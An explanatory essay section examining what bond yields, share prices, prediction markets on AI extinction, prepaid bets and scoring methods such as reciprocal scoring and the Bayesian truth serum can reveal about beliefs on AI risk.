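Under the interest-rate formula, the fall in yields implies rather odd beliefs. With risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth in spending by 0.049 percentage points a year. Or it would have lowered the perceived yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points, twice as much, as in the earlier example. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty played very little part.

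Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. Losing 1.47 points would remove at least half of America's current growth of 2% to 3%. A yearly risk can fall by 2.93 points only if it starts at least that high, which would mean a 59% chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years. Other news could have pushed the figures back up between releases, but it is still hard to believe that investors changed their minds this much, and always in the same direction. Björkegren's result would explain much of this puzzle, because the effects of open releases largely cancel out those of closed ones.

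Another explanation is that AI makes the economy grow but leaves many bond buyers poorer. The *g* in the formula is the growth those buyers expect in their own spending. If AI reduces their wages and they own few shares, *g* could be negative for them even during a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero.

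Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, richer households end up controlling more of the AI systems that replace workers, and interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives. The same economist got opposite answers from reasonable assumptions, which is a good reason not to infer much from the direction of interest rates alone.

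AI might also make rich people richer, and they might save most of the gains, as in a model by Ricardo Caballero that Andrews and Farboodi discuss. The extra savings would push rates down even if everyone expected to spend more in the future. Both explanations fit Björkegren's finding fairly well, because closed models might concentrate the profits in a few companies while open ones spread them. But Björkegren did not test this, and open models might instead raise yields by leading more firms to borrow and invest.

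AI could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, points out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. Official American rules of thumb imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The article estimates that 0.1 points of extra growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points, though its notes put the fall in yields at 1.01 points. Even at the smaller figure, yields would fall by 0.1 points if investors expected only about 0.014 points of extra growth.

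That change of mind is much more believable, but other prices don't support it very well. If Treasuries had become safer, the cost of insuring them against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost. Company bond yields also fell around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward, and the gap between company and government bond yields did not widen. Lustig and his co-authors expect part of the effect to come through lower inflation, which would not show up in the cost of default insurance, but yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

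PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors demand for lending for a long time. The premium could shrink if investors expected steadier government finances or wanted more safe assets. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it stands to gain if investors believe AI is good for bonds. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their study mainly adds evidence that investors take AI seriously enough to pay more for bonds with no direct connection to it.

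### Are yields the wrong place to look?

A government bond trader might doubt that yields reflect any forecast about AI. Traders rarely bet on events more than a year or two away. A war or a pandemic could ruin a ten-year bet on AI even if the forecast behind it were correct. A central bank that thought rates had risen too far could lower them by cutting its own rate or buying bonds. And software that costs almost nothing to copy might transform the economy without the surge in borrowing that usually pushes rates up.

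Companies are already borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued for this purpose. Central banks strongly influence short-term rates, but Chow and colleagues argue that this influence fades as wages and prices adjust. Holding real rates far too low for decades would lead to inflation. They therefore look at rates at maturities of ten years or more.

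The doubt about traders' time horizons is more serious. Halperin replies that market prices reflect expectations many years ahead, and cites a fall in share prices around the release of a widely read February 2026 essay that described mass layoffs caused by AI. But the essay was set in June 2028, only a little over two years later, so the example fits the trader's account equally well.

Andrews and Farboodi provide a better reply, because 20-year yields moved around AI releases whether or not bond traders talk about AI. An investor who correctly predicts that a new model will move yields can profit within weeks, but one who thinks the 30-year rate is too low because of what AI will do in 2045 may wait years for other investors to agree. Manifold's traders had the same problem with the wrestler's 9% chance of becoming president. So the change in yields when news arrives is probably a better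 guide to investors' views on AI than the level of yields on any given day.

### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond prices. In a simple model, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which dividends grow. If investors require a 7% return and dividends grow by 2% a year, the share is worth 20 times its dividend.

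If growth rises to 3% and risk aversion is 2, the interest-rate formula gives a required return of 9%, two points higher than before, and the share price falls to 16.7 times the dividend. With risk aversion of 0.5, the required return rises only to 7.5%, and the price rises to 22.2 times the dividend. Good news about growth can therefore raise or lower share prices. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction rises by one point, the required return rises to 8% and the price again falls to 16.7 times the dividend. Neither the American stock market as a whole nor shares of the chipmaker Nvidia showed much unusual movement around the AI releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study.

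People may also buy AI shares because they fear AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden advance that increases total spending in the economy by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so that the household spends 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs money, and people will pay extra for them as insurance, just as the programmer would pay 40 cents for a contract worth 30.

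Chen's table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its dividend. These are some of the results.

| Yearly chance of the sudden advance | Share of advances that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends. As a result, two very different beliefs can produce almost the same prices. Investors who see a 0.8% yearly chance of an advance and no danger of extinction would pay 21.2 times the dividend for AI shares. Those who see a 1% chance of an advance and a 20% risk that it kills everyone would pay 20.5 times. Real share prices are much too noisy to show which belief investors hold.

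The model shows that fear could raise AI share prices. It doesn't show that fear has raised them, because Chen compares the model only loosely with the American stock market, and faster profit growth would also make AI shares expensive. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, produced the paper as an experiment in automation. He supplied an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote nearly everything else. In a preface written without AI, he points out an error in one of the paper's later results, but the error does not affect the prices in the table.

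Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for evidence in actual stock returns. Shen collected 7,787 articles about AI risk that the Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025, and used software to sort their topics into seven kinds of risk. Four kinds appeared often enough to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then measured how strongly each company's shares tended to move when coverage of each risk was unexpectedly heavy. If investors dislike exposure to a risk, the shares most exposed to it should earn more on average to compensate their holders.

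Only misinformation passed this test reliably. Shares that did well when coverage of misinformation jumped went on to earn 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that did badly, after adjusting for the usual influences on returns. But this may have little to do with misinformation, because the biggest peaks in coverage came from political news, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen thinks that such news made future regulation clearer, and that investors want a higher return on companies that suffer when the rules are uncertain.

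Shen's study did not produce a usable measure for the category of unsafe or malfunctioning AI systems, so it can't show whether investors worry about losing control of AI. More articles might solve that problem for ordinary accidents. Extinction would be harder to study this way, because the method compares shares that are more and less exposed to a risk, and extinction would make all of them worthless.

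## Why a bet on catastrophe does not reveal what the bettor believes

Extinction is an uncollectable question, meaning that a winning bettor could not receive or use the winnings. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to a buyer, however likely they think the event is. Its price therefore doesn't show what buyers believe, even though a bet looks like a more direct way to get a forecast of extinction than share prices. Lesser catastrophes pose a milder version of this problem, because a dollar may not buy much after one.

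### What a trader would pay

Let *s* be the share of its worth that a dollar keeps after the event. It is 1 if life goes on as before and 0 if nobody is left. Suppose a trader who cares only about average gains thinks the event has probability *p*, and can buy a contract at price π. If the event happens, the trader gains 1 − π dollars, each worth only *s*. If it doesn't, the trader loses π dollars. The trader breaks even when

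*p* × *s*(1 − π) = (1 − *p*)π,

which rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

So the highest price a trader will pay, written as odds, is the trader's own odds multiplied by *s*. A trader might put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and expect dollars to keep a tenth of their worth afterwards. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.1 gives odds of 0.025, so the trader will pay at most 2.4 cents.

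Someone who sees a price of 2.4 cents but doesn't know *s* can't work out how likely the trader thinks a catastrophe is. The trader's probability is 2.4% if *s* is 1, 20% if *s* is 0.1 and 71% if *s* is 0.01. If *s* is 0, the trader will pay nothing, whether they think the chance is 1% or 99%.

The same distortion occurs in Tsakas's example of the paralysed husband and his wife. Changing the method of payment doesn't remove it. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler examined lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and showed that an expert's other stakes in the event can affect the probability the expert states.

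Two people with the same belief can also have different values of *s*. An Australian reader of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* was tempted to bet on nuclear war because they thought Australia's government was more likely than most to keep functioning. That would make a win more useful to this reader than to most traders, although the markets pay in US dollars, which might not be worth much after a nuclear war.

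The formula assumes that the trader would otherwise have saved the stake until after the event. If the trader would have spent it beforehand, staking a dollar means giving up a full dollar's worth of enjoyment. The trader in the example would then pay at most 2 cents for a "yes" contract (a 20% chance of a dollar worth 10 cents) and at most 80 cents for a "no" contract. Buying "no" at 80 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 20 cents, so this trader would not trade when the "yes" price is between 2 and 20 cents.

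### Bets on events linked to extinction

Extinction can also distort prices on questions that people would normally survive. If everyone dies before a bet is settled, it no longer matters who was winning, so a trader should consider only the cases in which humanity survives. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows that the break-even price is then the probability of the event given survival:

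price = P(event) × (1 − P(extinction if the event happens)) / (1 − P(extinction)).

Suppose a trader gives a 30% chance to a treaty that halts advanced AI by 2040, and thinks the risk of extinction by then is 5% with the treaty and 40% without it. The overall risk is 29.5%. If money matters to the trader only if humanity survives, they should pay up to 0.3 × 0.95 / 0.705, or about 40 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the treaty happens. Someone reading that price as a probability would conclude that the treaty was a third more likely than the trader believes.

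The effect is much smaller over short periods. The post applies its formula to a contract that paid out if China invaded Taiwan in 2025, which would have disrupted the supply of AI chips. If the risk of extinction that year is 3%, and an invasion would lower it to 0.2%, the contract's value rises from 9 cents to less than 9.3 cents.

### Real money loses its advantage

After extinction, mana would be as useless as dollars and nobody would be left to admire a Manifold trader's record, so *s* is zero for both currencies. Cash can pay for research that people wouldn't do for tokens, but nobody can profit from research showing that extinction is more likely than the price implies.

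Real money may even make the price less informative. If waiting for the payout costs nothing, a trader who cares only about profit should sell "yes" at any price above zero. A trader who enjoys making a point might buy "yes" with tokens because they believe it, and the purchase would then reveal something about their beliefs. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that the apparently guaranteed profit from "no" is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on human extinction.

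### The cost of waiting

The profit from buying "no" may not be worth having. Suppose someone is certain that AI won't kill everyone in the next ten years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents to them now, so they won't pay more than that for a "no" contract. If "yes" costs less than 32 cents, they have no financial reason to bet against it. For a contract that settles in 2100, they would have no reason to bet against "yes" at any price up to about 94 cents.

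People who fear extinction have no reason to buy a contract that pays out if it happens, and people who dismiss the risk may have no reason to sell one, so the price can stay at the level of the last trade.

Waiting distorts ordinary long-range markets too. If "yes" costs 20 cents, a buyer ties up 20 cents and a seller ties up 80. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model by Werner Antweiler in which this asymmetry pulls prices towards 50%. A mispricing of two cents can earn a buyer 11.1% but a seller only 2.5%, so buyers are more likely to find the wait worthwhile. An earlier study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade did find that unlikely events in the distant future were overpriced.

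Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Too few long-range markets have settled since then to show whether interest makes prices more accurate, so Maresca tested this on simulated markets with AI models as the traders. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years, with or without interest, and traders in every market had the same information. Maresca knew the true probabilities and could compare the prices with them directly.

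The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in Antweiler's model and between 4.7 and 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Without interest, traders in the two-year markets put 17% of their wealth into contracts. With interest, they put in 62%, and about 83% of the loss of accuracy disappeared.

That is encouraging for a question like whether AI will pass some test in 2028. It is weaker evidence about human traders, who may be less patient than language models or may prefer to hold shares. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, so if a trader spends $500 on contracts and the price halves, they earn interest on only $250, even if their forecast is right. Most forecasts of extinction also look much further ahead than two years.

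In a market on extinction itself, interest compensates people who bet on survival for waiting, but it doesn't help people who bet on extinction, because their winnings would be worthless. Interest would therefore attract more sellers but no buyers, and the price would fall towards zero whatever anyone believed. Without interest, the cost of waiting can keep the price up by deterring sellers. These distortions push the price in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

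### Manifold's extinction markets

People trade on extinction in many markets on Manifold. In mid-2026, a market opened by James Dillard on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%. It had 814 traders, a large number for Manifold.

Someone who thinks the chance is zero could pay 86 mana now and receive 100 in 2100. That is a return of about 0.2% a year, which hardly anyone would bother to collect. Manifold's loans make waiting less of a drawback, but a trader who wants more mana can surely find a better use for it.

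The price of 14% is higher than we might expect if profit were driving it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that traders have an incentive to bet on "no", because they at least have a chance of being paid. Yet the price is well above many forecasts from people who weren't trading. One trader in a Manifold discussion cited 1.4% from Metaculus and 1% to 6% from the XPT for extinction by 2100 from any cause. These figures are older than Dillard's price, so opinion may have shifted since.

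Traders describe the markets as polls. *The curve of AI death*, by a Manifold user who runs markets on AI disasters, says they "trade more like opinion polls", partly because people who bet "yes" would be dead by the time they won and partly because people who bet "no" can earn more elsewhere. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several more of these markets, including one on how AI would kill everyone, and a reader responded by calling such markets "mana-weighted polls".

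Giving more weight to traders with a lot of mana might help, since they have usually forecast other things well. But if accuracy is as unrelated to beliefs about long-run risks on Manifold as it was in the XPT, the weighted poll will be no better on extinction than one that counts everyone equally.

Prices on Manifold suggest that these markets are only loosely tied to profit. In the same discussion, a trader noticed that a market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced below a market on AI wiping out humanity. The trader blamed the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of thinking a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it. If traders could collect the payout, somebody could make money by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one, but the contract they bought here would pay only if they were dead.

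The other pair of markets appeared in a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, some time before 2025. A market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 7%. A near-copy stood at 12%, but its creator had promised to cancel it in 2027, which would undo the trades and leave nobody with a profit. We would expect this difference if some people sell "yes" in the ordinary market just to be paid when the world survives. But the prices come from a single moment, and different people may have traded in each market.

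Other users have tried to write a question that can pay out. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* plans to ask experts in 2100 what probability of an AI catastrophe people should have given in 2023. The price was 38%, from 17 traders. Winners or their heirs could collect, but the 38% is a forecast of what survivors will think. They might conclude either that the danger was never very great or that they had been lucky.

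### Paying the pessimist first

A bettor who expects to be dead can still enjoy money today. In a prepaid bet, the less worried person pays now, and the more worried person repays a larger sum later if the world is still there.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

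Suppose Yudkowsky puts the chance of losing the world at *p*, and the real interest rate is *r*. The repayment is 13 years away, so it costs him (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³ in today's money. He breaks even when this equals $100, or

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

At a real interest rate of 2%, he should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 35%. At 5%, the threshold falls to 6%. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years anyway, so he could accept even if he had no fear of AI. Caplan recognised this, writing that he saw the deal as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

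In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that this is a much better deal for him because he will double his money in under four years. The bet is also much more informative, because interest has less time to build up. The table gives the belief at which the worried person breaks even.

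| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, under 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | about 46% |
| 5% | 6% | about 40% |
| 10% | Any belief | about 28% |

The relevant rate is what the worried person would otherwise pay to borrow. Someone who relies on expensive credit might take Yudkowsky's terms only because they are cheap. Colbourn's terms would attract someone who wasn't worried only if their real borrowing rate were around 20%, so his acceptance is reasonably good evidence that he thinks the danger is large and near.

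Even so, a bet of this kind reveals only whether each person's probability of catastrophe is above or below a threshold set by the terms. Yudkowsky would have accepted the same terms if he had put the probability at 40% or at 99%, and Caplan would have offered them if he had put it at 10% or at one in a billion. To find out more, they would have had to haggle over the repayment until one of them refused.

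The sums are also small enough for other motives to matter. At Yudkowsky's request, Caplan had to announce that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities". Caplan had never lost a public bet, and he would win this one only if the world survived. Yudkowsky was presumably joking, and a person might well pay $100 to make a good joke or to get publicity.

Caplan thinks people who fear AI should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. But a cautious person who thinks extinction by 2030 is 60% likely could still refuse $100,000 in exchange for a promise to repay $200,000. By their own estimate, they would have a 40% chance of being alive and owing twice what they spent. *The curve of AI death* also advises against massive debt, even for people who expect AI soon.

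The lender also risks not being repaid, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Caplan could trust a public figure with $100, but for $100,000 he would probably want collateral, such as a house or money in a locked account. A worried borrower who had to lock up $200,000 in order to spend $100,000 would be better off spending the $200,000.

### Tickets to a refuge

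The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution in *Refuge Markets*: trade something that stays valuable as close to the end of the world as possible. He imagined a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power and a permanent staff of experts. Tickets would entitle amateurs to stay there during a particular period. If disaster struck then, the staff would seal the doors with the ticket holders inside.

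The ticket avoids the problem with *s* because it offers a place in a working shelter instead of money. That place becomes more valuable in a catastrophe, when money loses value.

Ticket prices would also rise and fall with things like interest rates and people's wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore adds a cheap hotel near each shelter, with similar comforts but little protection. He would measure danger by the number of hotel tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket. He cites a $2 million shelter that can keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. The scheme would need a subsidy, which he thinks is worthwhile for the information and for a better chance of human survival.

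Suppose a hotel ticket costs $100, and buyers would value a place in the shelter during a disaster at $5 million. If they think the chance of a disaster during the stay is 1 in 10,000, the protection is worth $500 to them, so a shelter ticket costs $600, or six hotel tickets. But if they expect the staff to honour only half the shelter tickets in an emergency, the same price implies that they think the chance is 1 in 5,000. As with *s*, an outsider sees only the product of several unknowns.

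Hanson's answer is to compare prices under different policies. Traders could buy some tickets valid only if a government begins, say, a programme to cool the climate, and others valid only if it doesn't. If a shelter ticket costs six hotel tickets without the programme and three and a half with it, the extra paid for protection halves from five hotel tickets to two and a half. That means traders think the programme would halve the risk, provided it wouldn't also change how likely the staff are to honour tickets. This comparison could help a government even if nobody knew the absolute risk.

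Using the price of shelter tickets to estimate the risk of catastrophe works much less well for AI. Fox objects in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the tickets matter only if shelters help, holders have time to reach them, and people still respect the tickets when the holders arrive. A shelter might save its occupants from a pandemic that somebody designed with AI, but an AI trying to kill everyone could probably find 36 people under an airport hotel. The ticket price would therefore leave out exactly the scenarios that most worry people like Yudkowsky.

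### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, accepts in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that refuge tickets might solve the problem of collecting winnings. He thinks the bigger problem is that people are irrational about such risks and markets rarely punish them for it. People who overestimate the danger and bet on it lose money steadily, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then.

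Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and two equally rich traders bet on it every year. The first correctly believes the chance is 2%, and the second believes it is zero. The price starts at 1 cent, the average of their beliefs. In each quiet year, the first trader's wealth falls by 2% relative to the second's. After 50 quiet years, the second trader has 73% of the money, and the price has fallen to about half a cent.

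There is a 36% chance of 50 quiet years in a row, so the careful trader could easily lose most of this contest despite being right. If people can survive the disaster and settle their bets, the disaster eventually ruins the complacent trader and corrects the price. If the disaster ends the market, the price is never corrected, because every market still open has had only quiet years.

Prediction markets are supposed to improve as money passes to people who have been right. In a market on extinction, money can pass only to people who bet on survival. This also weakens Hanson's comparison between policies, because a trader who thinks disaster is impossible will pay no extra for the shelter under any policy. Armstrong prefers markets on near misses, which are survivable and happen often enough for optimists as well as pessimists to lose money.

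### Which AI harms can a winner still collect on?

On many important questions about AI, the winner of a bet could collect the money. In August 2026 five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, agreed terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if America's real output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. It has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so ignoring the delay before the bet pays out, the bet is worth taking if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%.

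The value of money matters slightly even here. If growth makes the winners 15% richer and their risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar will be worth about 24% less to them, so *s* is 0.76 and the break-even belief rises from 20% to 25%. This correction is small compared with the one for extinction, and we can at least estimate it.

Tsakas has a method that doesn't require knowing *s*, provided money keeps some value after the disaster. Suppose the paralysed husband joins a drug trial in which he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which. The organisers ask her how likely he is to have had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, and pay her for accuracy. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took, so she has no reason to distort either answer.

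Suppose she answers that the chance he has the placebo is 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. Half of patients get the placebo, and her answers average out to 50% only if she gives recovery a 25% chance overall. The chance that he both has the placebo and recovers is then 20% of 25%, or 5%. Dividing that by the 50% chance that he has the placebo gives 10%, so the organisers can work out her real belief about his chance of recovery without the drug, even though they never asked for it.

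Tsakas shows that a doctor's diagnosis can replace the drug if the wife knows there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. An organiser could use a warning about an AI disaster in the same way. Forecasters would have to handle awkward conditional probabilities, and the payment would have to be worth something to them after the disaster. A larger payment can make up for an *s* of 0.1, but if *s* is zero, the method fails because the forecaster has no reason to think carefully about the question of what follows the disaster.

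The table gives a rough idea of where winnings would stop being useful.

| Event | Could a winner collect? |
|---|---|
| Growth of 15% in a year | Yes, though money might matter a little less |
| An AI accident costing $100 billion | Yes |
| A rogue AI kills a million people | Probably, outside the worst-hit places |
| AI kills more than 5% of humanity within three months | Doubtful: exchanges and currencies might fail |
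| AI takes permanent control and people survive | Depends on whether it respects their property |
| Human extinction | No |

Manifold's markets on the two events in the middle of the table have attracted very few traders. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths had eight traders, who gave a 3% chance of this happening before 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and stood at 5%. By comparison, Dillard's market had 814 traders, although nobody who bets "yes" on it can ever collect.

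Yudkowsky commented on the 5% market that if AI kills that many people, it most likely kills everyone. He thought it unlikely that AI would kill half a billion people and leave Manifold able to settle its bets. If he is right, a low price on a survivable disaster is little reassurance about extinction, because the most dangerous AI would kill everyone without first causing a smaller disaster that left bettors alive to be paid.

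## Rewarding forecasts on questions that cannot be settled

Nobody could collect payment for a correct forecast of human extinction after the event. But an organiser can pay forecasters today for matching something available sooner, such as other people's forecasts. The aim is to give forecasters a reason to do the research and report their honest conclusion, even if nobody will ever be able to check it against an outcome.

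### Predicting what another group will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess of their median is her own best guess of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

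Forecasters rewarded for matching each other might settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Once the other two have chosen an answer, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and everyone believes careful work leads to the same number, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too. On extinction, a quick search turns up the XPT's published medians, which forecasters could copy to match each other with little effort.

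In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with real answers. They asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned people to compete for $100 prizes for accuracy, to compete for the same prizes by coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The errors in the table are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. (The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few very inaccurate people raised the average.)

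| Group | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Both kinds of prize made people more accurate than the lottery did, and the two did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which also took into account the ranges people gave around their best guesses, prizes for accuracy worked slightly better (p = 0.03).

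This is good evidence that the method can replace an ordinary accuracy reward on short-term questions. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the superforecasters whom the other participants were trying to match were themselves competing for accuracy prizes on outcomes less than four weeks away. On extinction, neither group's forecasts could be scored against an outcome.

A second experiment came closer to that situation. In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so Karger and colleagues paid each person for being close to the other team's median. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were similar (a rank correlation of 0.83). Some of the ranking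 fits later research, including the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But both teams' combined forecasts put a three-week stay-at-home order first among the single policies, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. The order in the experiment was stricter than most that the studies examined, so the comparison is loose.

The forecasters also predicted the actual number of deaths. Their median forecasts were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. If the other team's median for 2020 was close to the combined median, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

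Most participants seem to have answered honestly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

Private information is a harder problem for reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article should ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for published articles, but an employee of an AI company who knows confidential results from an unreleased model can't expect the other team to know them. Reciprocal scoring would reward the employee for leaving out those results,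 even though such information is the reason to ask an insider.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for long-range scenarios, along with ordinary scoring where an outcome is available. They also suggest using the method to judge which questions are worth asking and which explanations are most insightful.

### The surprisingly common answer

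In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a method called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People then score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

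The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose an organiser asks a large group of specialists whether AI is likely to kill at least a million people this century. They all start out believing that the evidence is equally likely to be worrying, in which case 40% of specialists will conclude "yes", or reassuring, in which case only 10% will.

A specialist whose research points to "yes" puts the chance that the evidence is worrying at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. She therefore predicts that 34% of the group will say "yes" (80% of 40 plus 20% of 10). A specialist whose research points to "no" puts that chance at 40% and predicts that 22% will say "yes".

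If the evidence really is worrying, 40% say "yes", while the average prediction is that 26.2% will. "Yes" is more common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.40 / 0.262), or 0.42, even though most of the group said "no". The table gives all four scores.

| Answer | If the evidence is worrying | If the evidence is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| "No" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

The specialist who believes "yes" expects to score about 0.17 by saying "yes" and to lose more than 0.1 by saying "no". The specialist who believes "no" expects to score about 0.02 by saying "no" and −0.33 by saying "yes". Both do best by reporting what they believe, and neither has to guess and copy the majority's answer.

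Karger and colleagues cite large online experiments by Frank and co-authors in which the truth serum made people more honest. Honest answers can still be wrong, but Prelec and two co-authors proposed in 2017 that surprisingly common answers are also more likely to be right. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. The correct answer is therefore more common than the group predicts, even if only a minority gives it.

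Rewarding answers that are more common than forecasters predicted works when a minority knows something the majority has missed. The AI debate may not fit this pattern, because worried and sceptical forecasters have argued in public for years and know roughly how many people are on each side. If they accurately predict the share of people giving each answer, no answer will be surprisingly common and all the scores will be close to zero.

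### Markets that settle on a late forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that works without knowing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the probability towards that forecast.

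If a forecaster moves the probability from *q*₀ to *q*₁ and the market closes at *r*, the payment is proportional to

*r* ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Someone who raises the probability from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the market closes at 25%, and loses 0.037 if it closes at 10%.

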